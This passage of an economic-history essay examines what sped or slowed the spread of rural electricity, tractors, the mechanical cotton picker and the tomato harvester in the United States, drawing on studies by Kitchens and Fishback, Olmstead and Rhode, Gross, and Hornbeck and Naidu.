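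It is uncertain whether the code slowed or sped the spread of electricity. It raised the cost of a cheap installation, and the remark about London suggests that strict rules could deter investment. But that remark came from someone arguing for leniency, and Britain's many small electricity companies and long attachment to steam could also explain its slow start. The single code also spared manufacturers from designing for five sets of rules, and it gave owners and lenders a reason to trust wiring they could not judge for themselves. Motors spread quickly through factories in the decade after the code appeared, so it did not block them. To learn more, a researcher would need to compare cities where insurers enforced the code strictly with similar cities where they did not.

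The federal government later designed its own electrical safety code to fit with the insurers' work. When the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, drafted a code in 1915 to protect people from electrical accidents, its staff arranged with the fire-code committee to avoid conflict and overlap between the two codes.

### Farms that utilities would not serve

Fire insurers could influence only buildings that had electricity. By 1930 almost every major American city and town had it, but only 10 percent of farms did, up from 3.2 percent in 1925. The Great Depression nearly halted farm electrification, and the share reached only 10.9 percent in 1935.

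Private utilities held back from building rural lines because a few farmhouses could need as much wire as several city blocks. According to a history in the magazine *Asterisk*, utilities estimated that a rural line would cost $1,356 a mile or more, and they would usually build one only if customers paid the full cost in advance, which few farmers could do.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Its first head, the engineer Morris Cooke, preferred to work through private utilities and offered them cheap loans if they would charge farmers affordable rates. They declined because they expected the lines to lose money at those rates. Many cities could not legally extend service far beyond their limits, so Cooke turned to farmers' cooperatives, non-profit companies owned by their customers. Kitchens and Fishback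 (2013) report in *Flip the Switch* that cooperatives received 90 percent of the agency's loans.

A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, roughly three per mile. Three quarters of the customers were farms, and the rest were schools, churches and small shops. The agency charged about 3 percent interest over 25 years, when a private lender would have charged 5 or 6. Its engineers also doubled the distance between poles, removed bulky hardware and had crews build lines in assembly-line fashion. By 1937 the agency was building lines for about $850 a mile.

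The table separates the effect of cheap loans from the effect of cheap construction. It gives the monthly loan payment per customer on a typical project at two building costs, the utilities' estimate and the roughly $920 a mile implied by the $230,000 loan.

| Cost of the line | Loan at 5 percent | Loan at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,356 a mile | $2.48 | $2.01 |
| $920 a mile | $1.68 | $1.36 |

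Cheaper construction alone saves 80 cents a month, compared with 47 cents for cheaper interest alone. The construction saving is less certain because it relies on an estimate from the utilities, which had reason to make rural lines look expensive.

Loan payments were a minor part of a cooperative's costs. About three quarters of its payments went to wholesale electricity, so anyone who controlled the nearest power station could ruin a project by charging slightly more. Cooke rejected applications when the proposed rate was too high. If a cooperative could not get power for about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the agency could lend it money for a generating plant, usually a diesel one. Such plants took only about 3.7 percent of the loans, but the option gave cooperatives an alternative to the local supplier and probably strengthened their bargaining position.

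### How the utilities fought back

Private utilities had turned down the loans, but they did not want cooperatives to take the territory. Some sent representatives to farmers' meetings to ask loaded questions about what would happen if the cooperative defaulted, though a member risked only a five-dollar fee. Kitchens and Fishback conclude that the fears this raised were enough to delay or prevent some cooperatives, but they don't estimate how many. Utilities also bought newspaper advertisements, paid professors to lecture against cooperatives, and lobbied Congress and state legislatures to tax them heavily.

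Private utilities' most effective tactic against cooperatives may have been the "spite line". Most states barred cooperatives from areas that a private utility already served, so a utility could bring power sooner to a few wealthy farmers and make the surrounding district off-limits. Even where the law let a cooperative serve the neighbours, it would have lost its best customers and had to spread the cost of the line over the rest, who might still go without power.

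The agency's lawyers responded by drafting a model state law that recognised electric cooperatives, and 23 states had passed it by 1940. In many of those states, the law also freed cooperatives from the state utility regulator. Field staff explained to farmers how to map a route and apply for a loan. A travelling "electrical circus" demonstrated appliances, because a cooperative could charge less if its members used more electricity.

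By 1940 REA loans had paid for more than 250,000 miles of line and connected over 956,000 farms, more than American utilities had connected in the previous half-century. In the 2015 published version of their study, Kitchens and Fishback credit the loans with doubling the number of electrified farm homes within five years. Nearly half of farms had power by 1945, 96 percent by 1956, and later more than 98 percent.

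How much of this would have happened without the agency depends on how fast the private utilities would have connected farms. If they had resumed at the late-1920s rate of about 1.4 percentage points a year, only a quarter of farms would have had power by 1945. If adoption had instead picked up again along the S-curve fitted to the 1925 and 1930 figures, more than half would have had it by then, slightly ahead of what actually happened. The first assumption is more believable, because the utilities had presumably connected the nearest and richest farms first, and in 1935 they refused to build for the rest even with cheap loans. The agency very probably sped up rural electrification, but the national figures can't show by how many years.

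### What the loans did for farms

Kitchens and Fishback asked a different question: did the loans make farming more productive? They studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, in the regions where most projects were. For each outcome, such as the value of farm output, they compared a year before the loans with 1939 or 1940:

$$\ln Y_{i,\text{after}}-\ln Y_{i,\text{before}}=\alpha+\beta R_i+\gamma X_i+\delta N_i+\varepsilon_i$$

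Here *Y* is the outcome in county *i*, and *R* is the value of REA loans per farm. *X* covers conditions in the county before the loans, and *N* covers money from Roosevelt's other recovery programmes, whose effects could otherwise be mistaken for those of the loans. Looking at changes within each county removes the effect of permanent features such as good soil. Since the REA favoured places near the existing grid, Kitchens and Fishback also controlled for the distance to the nearest power station and transmission line.

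The average loan of $77 per farm, in 1967 prices, was associated with about 3 percent more farm output than a county would otherwise have had. Output was falling almost everywhere in the 1930s, so the loans mostly limited the decline. In counties that received them, output fell by about 12 percent on average, compared with an estimated 15 percent without them. The value of farmland and buildings per acre fell by about 16 percent instead of 20. The loans also accounted for roughly an eighth of the fall in infant mortality. They had little effect on manufacturing or population size.

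Kitchens and Fishback tested whether the loans of the late 1930s were correlated with changes in the 1920s, which the loans could not have caused. They had data for only some outcomes, but for those they found no relationship after adding controls, so counties that later got loans had not already been pulling ahead. The two distances explain just 3.3 percent of the variation in loans per farm. Other differences between counties must explain most of it, and one may have been how well local farmers could organise. Well-organised farmers might have recovered faster from the Depression even without electricity, and a check on the 1920s would not necessarily reveal that.

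The loans cost taxpayers little. Compared with a loan at 5 percent, the low interest rate was worth about 19 percent of the sum lent at the time the agency made the loans. By the end of 1942 only 3 percent of borrowers were behind on interest and 0.7 percent on principal, while more than half were ahead on principal. The government's scheme for refinancing home mortgages in the same decade foreclosed on a fifth of its borrowers. The farm loans' record is evidence against the utilities' belief that electricity for poor farms could not pay for itself. Cooperatives did have free legal and engineering help and no shareholders expecting a profit, but Cooke had offered the utilities cheap loans first.

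## The tractor, 1910 to 1960

American farmers switched to tractors one at a time over about half a century. A farmer in the 1920s could not get electricity until someone built a line to him, but he could buy a tractor from a dealer if he had the money. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. A mature horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and farm animals as a whole ate the output of roughly 22 percent of the country's harvested cropland. Yet tractors did not outnumber work animals until 1954, when, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), farms had nearly 4.7 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules.

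### A machine for part of the work

The first mechanical rivals to the horse were steam engines on wheels. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes machines of more than 30,000 pounds that sank into all but the driest soils. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were also huge. The Bull of 1913 was the first truly small and agile tractor, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first to be mass-produced. By the early 1920s the Fordson accounted for about three quarters of American tractor sales.

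The Fordson could plough and pull a grain harvester, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn or cotton without ruining the crop. Daniel Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 estimate that such tractors could do 77 percent of the field work for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. A corn farmer still needed four to six horses to weed between the rows, and five or six could do all the work on his farm, so a tractor would have saved him almost nothing.

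International Harvester, the largest maker of farm equipment, solved this problem with the Farmall, which it first built in 1924 and sold widely from 1925. It stood high off the ground, its wheels could move in or out to fit the rows, and a spinning shaft at the back drove the implement it towed. Ford had no project to build such a tractor. International Harvester had begun its own by 1919, but its executives voted in 1921 to stop paying for it, and only a special fund set aside by the company's president kept it going.

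Gross tested how much the design mattered by comparing about a thousand Midwestern counties. Soil and climate largely determine whether a county grows wheat or corn, so he could treat the crop as given. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with a rise of 0.4 points in the share of farms with tractors, while land in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. These results held when he controlled for farm size, mortgage debt, the number of horses and the distance to the nearest dealers' depot. When farmers reported the age of their newest tractor in the 1940 census, those in wheat counties tended to have one from before 1930, and those in corn counties one from after 1935.

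Gross estimates that if tractors had spread through corn country as fast as through wheat country, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one by 1930, saving work equal to a tenth of the region's hired farm labour. By 1940 the difference would have almost disappeared. This suggests that manufacturers' slowness to design a row-crop tractor delayed adoption by corn farmers by several years, assuming they would have bought a suitable machine as eagerly as wheat farmers bought the Fordson. Gross argues that tractor makers invest too little in versatility because they gain little from the new implements that other firms can sell for a more versatile tractor.

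After the Farmall, improvements came quickly. Allis-Chalmers put rubber tyres on its tractors in 1932, which made them useful for hauling and in some jobs increased their pull by as much as half. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had rubber tyres. General-purpose models like the Farmall rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940. By then most farmers could have managed without horses, but about four fifths of those with tractors still had some.

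### Why horses stayed cheap

Many economic historians tried to explain the delay by calculating the farm size above which a tractor cost less than horses. On this view, small farms could not spread the price of the machine over enough acres. But farmers could add land to make a tractor worthwhile. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. Owners with little land could also plough for their neighbours for a fee, and studies from 1915 to 1922 found at least 40 percent of tractors doing such work.

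In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode therefore estimated the two effects together, using figures for 48 states in eight years between 1920 and 1959:

$$S=a_T T+a_X X_S+a_Z Z \qquad T=b_S S+b_X X_T+b_Z Z$$

Here *S* is the logarithm of cropland per farm, and *T* is the logarithm of the odds that a farm had a tractor (farms with one divided by farms without). *Z* covers influences on both, such as region and year. To separate cause from effect, each equation needs a variable that directly affects only one of *S* and *T*. The assumptions are that the cost of tractors and fuel affected farm size mainly through tractors, and that land rents and a state's date of settlement affected tractors only through farm size. Under these assumptions, a 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent increase in the odds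 raised cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent.

Growth in farm size explains only about 8 percent of the rise in the odds from 1920 to 1960. Falling tractor and fuel prices relative to farm wages explain another 22 percent. Most of the rise appears only as a change over time, which Olmstead and Rhode link to better machines and the spread of information. Their explanation is plausible, especially given Gross's results, but their regression doesn't measure either factor directly.

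The threshold studies also took the prices of horses and feed as given, although tractors were pushing both down. Horses live for many years, so when demand for them fell, the supply could not shrink quickly and the price dropped. After allowing for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. Tractors also made feed cheaper, because they raised farm output and freed land that had grown oats and hay. Each tractor sold therefore made horses slightly cheaper for farmers who had not bought one, whereas in the earlier factory example the old drive cost 100 a year to run whatever other owners did.

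Suppose, with invented numbers, that horses and tractors each do a farm's work for $100 a year, and that a better tractor then does it for $80. Some farmers switch and sell their horses, and the prices of horses and hay fall until horse power costs nearly $80 too. A researcher who compares costs that year will find almost no difference and may conclude that the tractor had no great advantage. But if a horse now sells for less than it costs to raise, breeders stop raising them, and the horses still on farms are not replaced as they wear out.

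Olmstead and Rhode found that this had begun by the early 1920s. They compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing a colt. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio of price to cost cut the number of colts relative to horses by roughly 7 to 9 percent. In six breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) typically fell by more than two thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing half the colts needed to maintain the herd. The average working animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 by 1935.

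How long the transition took therefore depends on what one counts, as their figures show.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

Tractors took a little over thirty years to go from 10 to 90 percent of pulling power on farms, about as long as electric motors took in factories. New investment shifted much sooner. From the mid-1920s on, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the power that farmers were adding, except at the bottom of the Depression in 1932 and 1933. Horses were still dominant in 1930, although most new investment was already going to tractors.

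Falling horse prices may also have delayed the spread of tractors in places where few farmers had bought one. Only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor in 1925, yet horses there cost half what they had in 1920. Some of these horses came from places that were mechanising. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to reduce the supply near their own customers. Sharecropping was another obstacle to tractors in the South.

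### Slow adoption without barriers

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that improvements in tractors and changes in wages are enough to explain why tractors spread slowly. In their model, farmers can borrow freely and rent any amount of tractor, horse, labour or land, and they always choose the cheapest combination. The model's index of tractor quality more than doubles between 1920 and 1955. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses need more labour than tractors for the same work, so higher wages favour tractors.

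With the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model closely matches the real number of tractors over time. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. If tractors are assumed never to have improved, it predicts far fewer throughout the period.

The model fits closely partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that farm output would match in every year. It also did better than chance on things they had not designed it to match, including farm employment and the price of land. The model can explain the national curve without barriers, but this doesn't show that there were none. Gross objects that a single national measure of quality hides the main problem, since before the Farmall no price cut would have let a corn farmer replace his horses.

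Manuelli and Seshadri also disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about horse prices. When they held horse prices at their 1910 level, tractor adoption hardly changed, because the animals were a small part of the cost of farming with horses. This weakens the idea that cheap horses slowed adoption, but it may not settle the matter, because feed was the major expense and their experiment, as they describe it, fixed the price of the animals.

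The model also treats tractor prices as given, although manufacturers had some control over them. In January 1922 Ford cut the Fordson from $625 to $395, and about two thirds of the country's tractor makers went out of business between 1921 and 1924. By 1929 International Harvester sold 60 percent of wheeled tractors and Deere 21 percent. When most prices collapsed between 1929 and 1933, tractor prices barely moved, so tractors became more expensive relative to what farmers earned. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that this slowed the spread of tractors.

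### Credit and the New Deal

Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, calculated that nearly twice as many Corn Belt farmers should have bought a tractor in the 1920s as did. Yet the share who owned one rose from 25 to 40 percent during the Depression. She attributes the earlier delay to money. Farmers needed a large sum to buy a tractor, then cash for fuel and loan payments every year, whatever the price of corn, while horses ate what the farm grew.

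President Roosevelt's New Deal reduced both risks. The Commodity Credit Corporation helped support crop prices, and the Farm Credit Administration offered loans on better terms. Clarke, in *Regulation and the Revolution in United States Farm Productivity*, stresses that the effect on tractors was unintended, since the programmes aimed to rescue farmers' incomes.

Her estimate relies on a threshold of about 100 acres, so the objections to thresholds apply to it. Tractors also improved greatly in the 1930s, which would have led more farmers to buy them even without federal help. The economist William White pointed out that many of the supposedly cash-starved farmers were buying cars. Around 1930, about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car and 25 percent had a tractor, although Ford and International Harvester both offered credit. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the first to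 buy tractors in the 1920s, despite foreclosure rates near 50 percent.

Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, used spending records for 3,018 counties to test whether New Deal spending sped up the adoption of tractors. A plain comparison showed little effect, but it could mislead, because the government sent more money to places in trouble, where farmers were buying fewer tractors. So they looked for differences in spending that came from politics or geography, such as whether a county's congressman sat on the agriculture committee or how often its voters changed parties. They estimated that each extra dollar of farm loans per person on farms raised the growth in tractor numbers over the decade by about 0.47 percent. Public works and relief spending also raised it, perhaps by keeping workers nearby for the harvest. Payments for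 taking land out of crops had a weaker and uncertain effect, and some of that land went to growing feed for horses.

The result for loans supports Clarke, but it is fragile. Some of the political and geographical factors predicted spending only weakly, and the estimate for loans nearly doubled when Fishback and colleagues allowed for farm size and tenancy. A comparison between counties also cannot easily capture the effect of price supports, which helped growers of a crop everywhere at once. Federal credit probably sped up tractor buying in the 1930s, but nobody has measured the effect well.

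### The horse lobby

By early 1920, people who made their living from horses had organised the Horse Association of America, backed by horse breeders, harness and horseshoe makers, hay and grain interests, and carriage and wagon builders, according to The Battalion's *Horse Association of America Fully Organized* (1920). Its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, campaigned mainly through the press. In *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss*, a Utah newspaper reported his argument that cars, trucks and tractors had released millions of acres from growing feed, flooding the market for human food. The association also blamed tractors for many farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, arguing that farmers who had once grown their own power now had to buy it.

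Dinsmore had a point about the land, since Olmstead and Rhode think the extra acreage almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices. But a farmer who kept his horses to hold up the price of oats would have paid the whole cost himself without noticeably changing the price. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation made a similar appeal for more horses and fewer tractors, and a newspaper editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, attacked it as a retreat to a more primitive age. Tractor makers advertised too, and a 1932 Farmall brochure reproduced in History Nebraska's *Tractor vs. Horses* claimed that tractors ploughed at less than half the cost of horses.

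During the Depression, Time magazine reported Dinsmore's announcement that the horse was again the chief source of power on Midwestern farms. On a tour of Illinois and Iowa, he had counted an average of 18 horses at field work for every tractor. Breeding recovered a little in the mid-1930s, but the price of horses had also recovered relative to the cost of raising them, and low wages had made the horse's need for labour less of a handicap. Prices and wages explain the revival without any help from the association.

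Neither Olmstead and Rhode nor Gross records any tax or restriction on tractors that the association won. The federal government did not obviously take either side. Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* describes a Department of Agriculture that often put more effort into studying the change than directing it, perhaps because many of its leaders had grown up with draft animals, though historians have not examined its role closely. The clearest sign of the lobby's weakness is that many horse breeders were leaving the business while their association was telling farmers that the horse had a future.

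Apart from farmers and manufacturers, the government had the most influence on the pace, mostly without intending to. Federal lenders wanted to save farms from failing. The Second World War probably had a larger effect than their loans, because it drew workers away and cut the farm population by about a fifth, and Manuelli and Seshadri attribute much of the tractor's later spread to rising wages. Manufacturers had the most direct control, because a few of them decided what a tractor could do and what it cost. International Harvester's executives nearly cancelled the Farmall in 1921, and it is hard to say how long corn farmers would have waited for a row-crop tractor if they had. Deere brought one out in 1928, but by then it had the Farmall to copy.

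## The cotton picker and the tomato harvester, 1927 to 1989

By the 1920s cotton growers could plough with a tractor, but they still needed people to pick the crop by hand. Cotton bolls ripen at different times, so pickers went over the same field several times each autumn. In the South many pickers belonged to sharecropping families, who worked a plot for a landowner in return for part of the crop. A landowner who needed these families at harvest usually took them on for the whole year, so a tractor that did the spring work saved him little.

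Landowners also worked to keep labour plentiful. Southern states had laws against hiring away another planter's workers and against being unemployed and homeless. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that politicians deliberately withheld education from people who might otherwise have moved away. If cheap labour delayed mechanization, a place that suddenly lost its workers should have mechanized sooner than its neighbours.

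### The flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. In the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, the Red Cross housed nearly half of the Black population in camps that white planters effectively ran. Planters could apply to have their workers sent back to them. National Guardsmen whipped 21 Black workers they caught trying to leave one camp. The Delta & Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, opened its own camp and moved its workers there by special train.

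Many families left for Chicago and other Northern cities anyway. That November a trade journal reported that at least two thirds of the families had left parts of the Mississippi Delta, the flat cotton country in the northwest of the state, and that farm-machinery salesmen were busy there.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the flood as a natural experiment. They followed 163 cotton-growing counties in four states from 1900 to 1970 and estimated

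$$Y_{ct}=\beta_t F_c+\alpha_{st}+\alpha_c+\theta_t X_c+\varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here *Y* is the logarithm of an outcome, such as the value of farm machinery, in county *c* and year *t*, and *F* is the share of the county's land that the flood covered. The two *α* terms account for permanent differences between counties and changes that affected a whole state in a given year. *X* covers the county's earlier history and geography, including its distance from the river. *β* is the remaining gap in *Y* each year between a fully flooded county and a dry one, relative to the gap before the flood.

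By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen about 14 percent in a fully flooded county relative to a dry one. Census records that trace individuals show Black residents of flooded counties were 14 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to leave their county during the 1920s. White residents were no more likely to leave, and more white people moved in.

The machinery came later. In 1930 flooded and dry counties had similar amounts relative to their starting points. By 1940 the value of farm machinery was 46 percent higher in a fully flooded county with controls for geography, and 81 percent higher without them. The number of tractors also rose much faster in percentage terms, but from almost nothing, so the gain in 1940 was only about four extra tractors per hundred farms. Nobody could yet buy a working cotton picker, which limited how far any planter could mechanize.

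Hornbeck and Naidu tested whether counties along a large river would have developed differently even without a flood. Among 243 counties near other large Southern rivers, those closest to the water neither lost Black residents nor mechanized faster. The gap between flooded and dry counties also kept widening. If the flood had only led owners to replace destroyed equipment with newer models, the gap should have appeared at once and then closed as dry counties replaced their own equipment. The estimates for the 1950s and 1960s are less secure, because by then the picker and other changes were reaching different counties at different times.

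Landowners had reason to resist. Farmland did not rise in value after the flood, so planters who modernized do not seem to have become richer as a result. They mechanized because they had lost the cheap labour they preferred.

### The Rust brothers

Inventors had struggled to build a cotton picker since before the Civil War. Many tried a spindle, a spinning rod that winds the cotton out of the boll. Smooth spindles gripped the cotton poorly, and barbed ones gripped it better but made it hard to strip off. In 1927 John Rust, who had grown up picking cotton in Texas, remembered how it stuck to his fingers in the morning dew. He licked a nail, twirled it in some cotton and found it worked. In 1931 a machine he had built with his brother Mack, an engineer, became the first to pick a 500-pound bale in a day, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*.

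Hundreds of planters, bankers and officials watched the brothers' picker at work near Stoneville, Mississippi, in August 1936. Time's *Science* column reported that it picked 400 pounds in an hour, about four days' work for an average person, and cost a dollar an hour to run. The machine also knocked cotton to the ground, and spectators estimated that the leaves and trash it gathered would cut the grower's return by $3 to $7 a bale. The field yielded about three times the national average.

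The mechanical cotton picker frightened people during the Depression. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace passed on a warning, printed in Time, that an efficient picker might displace more than half a million tenant families. A newspaper in Jackson, Mississippi, called for sinking the picker and its plans in the river. Edward Crump, the political boss of Memphis, predicted that Tennessee could pass a law against it, though there is no sign that the state did.

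The brothers were socialists and shared the fear. John Rust told Time that putting the machine on the market in the usual way would throw 75 percent of workers in sharecropping country out of their jobs. "We are not willing that this should happen," he said. The brothers tried to steer how the machine was used by proposing to lease it instead of selling it, and only to growers who agreed to pay a minimum wage, limit working hours and employ no children.

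They also tried to show another way to use the picker. In April 1936 they became trustees of a cooperative plantation near Hillhouse, Mississippi, where twenty families were to harvest with the Rust picker and sell their cotton together (Time, *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936*, 1936). The farm closed in 1942. Yelnosky's (2023) thesis on the farm describes a lasting disagreement between the founders, who believed in large cooperative farms, and the former sharecroppers who lived there and wanted land of their own.

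The lease terms did not last long either. Planters in the Depression wanted every advantage they could get, and by December 1937 the brothers had changed the plan (Science News, *Rust Brothers Change Original Plan to Lease Cotton-Pickers*, 1937). John Rust still held to the aim in 1944, when he had a large manufacturer behind him and told Time that he would use his earnings to set up a foundation for displaced cotton workers. He eventually became wealthy, repaid his backers and endowed college scholarships in Arkansas and Mississippi.

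### Whether scruples slowed the picker

The brothers' conscience probably delayed the picker very little. They were trying to produce it quickly and promised 500 machines for the 1937 season, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*. They had made ten by the 1936 demonstration and never raised the money for a factory. In 1940 they sold their workshop equipment to stay solvent.

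The picker also didn't work well enough. In one wet season the machines sank into the Delta mud, and in later trials the spindles bent and the tracks that drove them wore out. John Rust told Fortune magazine that he had known the picker "wasn't commercially feasible". Surviving accounts don't rule out that the lease terms put off some investors or customers, but a machine that broke down and lowered the price of the cotton it picked would have been hard to sell on any terms.

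The Rust brothers could not have stopped others from building a cotton picker. International Harvester, the maker of the Farmall tractor, had been working on pickers since 1922. It shut down its project after the stock market crash of 1929, revived it as the Depression eased, and announced in December 1942 that it had a commercial machine. By then it had spent $5.25 million over two decades. If the Rusts had perfected their picker in 1936 and withheld it, growers would have waited at most about twelve years for International Harvester's. An inventor who holds back alone can delay a technology only until the next inventor catches up, and the same limit would apply to an AI developer that paused alone.

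The American government caused a more definite delay, for reasons unrelated to farm workers. In 1943 the War Production Board, which rationed steel and other materials, refused International Harvester permission to build a picker factory. Growers wanted machines badly by then, because so many workers had left for the army and Northern factories that some crops rotted in the fields. The company began commercial production in Memphis in April 1948, more than five years after declaring its picker ready.

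### Where machine picking paid

Growers in the Southeast went from 10 to 90 percent adoption of the picker faster than those in any other region, in nine years against sixteen nationally, but they started last. In the 1950s the economist James Street blamed the South's slowness mainly on its customs and institutions, including the poor schools that came with racial discrimination and a paternalism in which planters offered workers protection and some security in return for loyalty.

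Heinicke and Grove doubt that such institutions mattered much after 1948. Western growers reached 10 percent machine picking in 1951, growers in the four states around the Mississippi Delta in 1953, and those in the Southeast in 1960. The Delta states started soon after the West, even though their racial order and schooling were much like the Southeast's. The pattern is weaker at 20 percent, where both gaps are about four years, but institutions that the two Southern regions shared still can't explain why one lagged behind the other.

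Weather and land explain more. Western growers could run a picker for four times as many hours a season because their autumns were drier and their growing seasons longer. Their fields were large and flat, and their yields were nearly double those of the Southeast, so they spread the cost of the machine over much more cotton. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) shows the effect in its compiled estimates of machine and hand picking costs, given in cents per pound of cleaned cotton at 1960 prices.

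| Year | West: machine | West: hand | Delta states: machine | Delta states: hand | Southeast: machine | Southeast: hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| 1953 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 1957 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| 1961 | 3.7 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 1964 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

In 1949 a Western cotton grower saved 6.2 cents a pound by switching from hand to machine picking, while one in the Southeast would have lost 0.4 cents. Of that 6.6-cent difference, 4.2 cents came from cheaper machine picking in the West and 2.4 from cheaper hand picking in the Southeast. By this rough measure, cheap labour accounts for a little over a third of the gap. In the Southeast the two methods cost about the same for most of the 1950s, and growers switched rapidly once the machine was reliably cheaper.

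The table also shows that machine picking was already cheaper in the Delta states in 1949 but spread slowly there. One reason is that growers needed people to thin and weed the cotton by hand until good herbicides arrived in the late 1950s, and those people could also pick. Hand-picked cotton sold for more, too. Some planters chose not to dismiss long-standing workers and let their numbers fall as people left. The Hopson plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop by machine from 1944, while a much larger operation in Arkansas, Lee Wilson and Co., began only in the late 1950s. Paternalism may therefore have slowed some planters, even if it doesn't explain the regional pattern.

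Heinicke and Grove also estimated how costs affected the share of cotton that machines picked in twelve states from 1949 to 1964. A 4 percent fall in the cost of machine picking, about the average for a year, raised that share by nearly two percentage points. The share rose by an average of 4.3 points a year. Higher pay for pickers sometimes went with less machine picking, the opposite of what one would expect. This is probably because growers who bought machines needed fewer people, so wages fell where machines spread. A regression on state averages can't separate this from the effect of wages on growers' decisions.

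The same problem underlies a dispute over whether machines drove workers off the land or replaced those who had already gone. In *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000), Holley argues that Delta growers mechanized after labourers had left for better opportunities. An earlier study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages. Grove and Heinicke point out that real picking wages fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, whereas they should have risen if workers had been leaving faster than growers could replace them. Grove and Heinicke estimate that falling demand for pickers played the larger role, and that this fall came from machines, lower cotton prices and federal limits on planting.

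This evidence supports a narrower claim about cheap labour than the flood study alone suggests. Labour shortages got growers interested in machines in the flooded counties and again during the Second World War. But in the 1950s the picker spread even as labour got cheaper, because the cost of machine picking fell faster.

Federal policy both slowed and sped up mechanization. Between 1956 and 1958 the Soil Bank programme paid farmers to take land out of cotton, which left 4.9 million acres unplanted in 1958 alone. That reduced the need for picking, by hand or machine, and mechanization stalled in the Delta states, though bad weather contributed. In 1967 Congress extended the minimum wage to farm workers, which more than doubled cotton pickers' pay to a dollar an hour. Holley says this ended the demand for hand labour, but by then machines were already picking about nine tenths of the crop.

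### The end of the bracero programme

A government can also make labour scarce by admitting fewer foreign workers. From 1942, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers hire Mexican seasonal workers, known as braceros. By the 1950s almost half a million a year came to work on farms, usually for six weeks to six months. To raise the pay and employment of American farm workers, the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage that employers had to pay braceros in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme at the end of 1964.

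Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether ending the bracero program raised farm wages and domestic farm employment. They compiled the first state-by-state counts of braceros from government and presidential archives, then compared states that had depended heavily on braceros with states that had none. The most dependent states lost about a third of their hired seasonal workers, but farm wages and domestic farm employment followed much the same path in both groups. Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz had claimed success because farm wages rose in 1965, but they also rose in states without braceros.

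Their model explains how so many workers could leave without pushing up pay. In a state where braceros make up 30 percent of farm workers, losing them raises wages by about 12 percent if farmers cannot change their equipment, methods or crops. If farmers can buy more of the equipment they already use, wages rise by about 3 percent. If some farms already use a method that needs fewer workers and others can switch to it, wages do not rise at all. Any rise would make more farmers switch, reducing the demand for workers until pay returned to its old level.

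Growers did respond in this way, adopting machines where suitable ones existed and otherwise growing less of the crops that needed a lot of labor. The data did not fit the wage increase that the model predicts when methods stay the same. But if workers moved between states in search of better pay, wages could have risen across the whole country, and comparing states would miss that.

As with the New Deal farm loans, the government changed the pace of mechanization while aiming at something else. Ending the programme sped up mechanization so much only because growers had machines to turn to. For a crop that no machine could harvest, the same policy reduced production.

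### The tomato harvester

Processing tomatoes, the kind used for canning and sauces, had long relied on braceros. Machines picked about 1 percent of California's crop in 1963 and 95 percent in 1968. A logistic curve through those two figures takes about three years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, far less time than the cotton picker took in any region.

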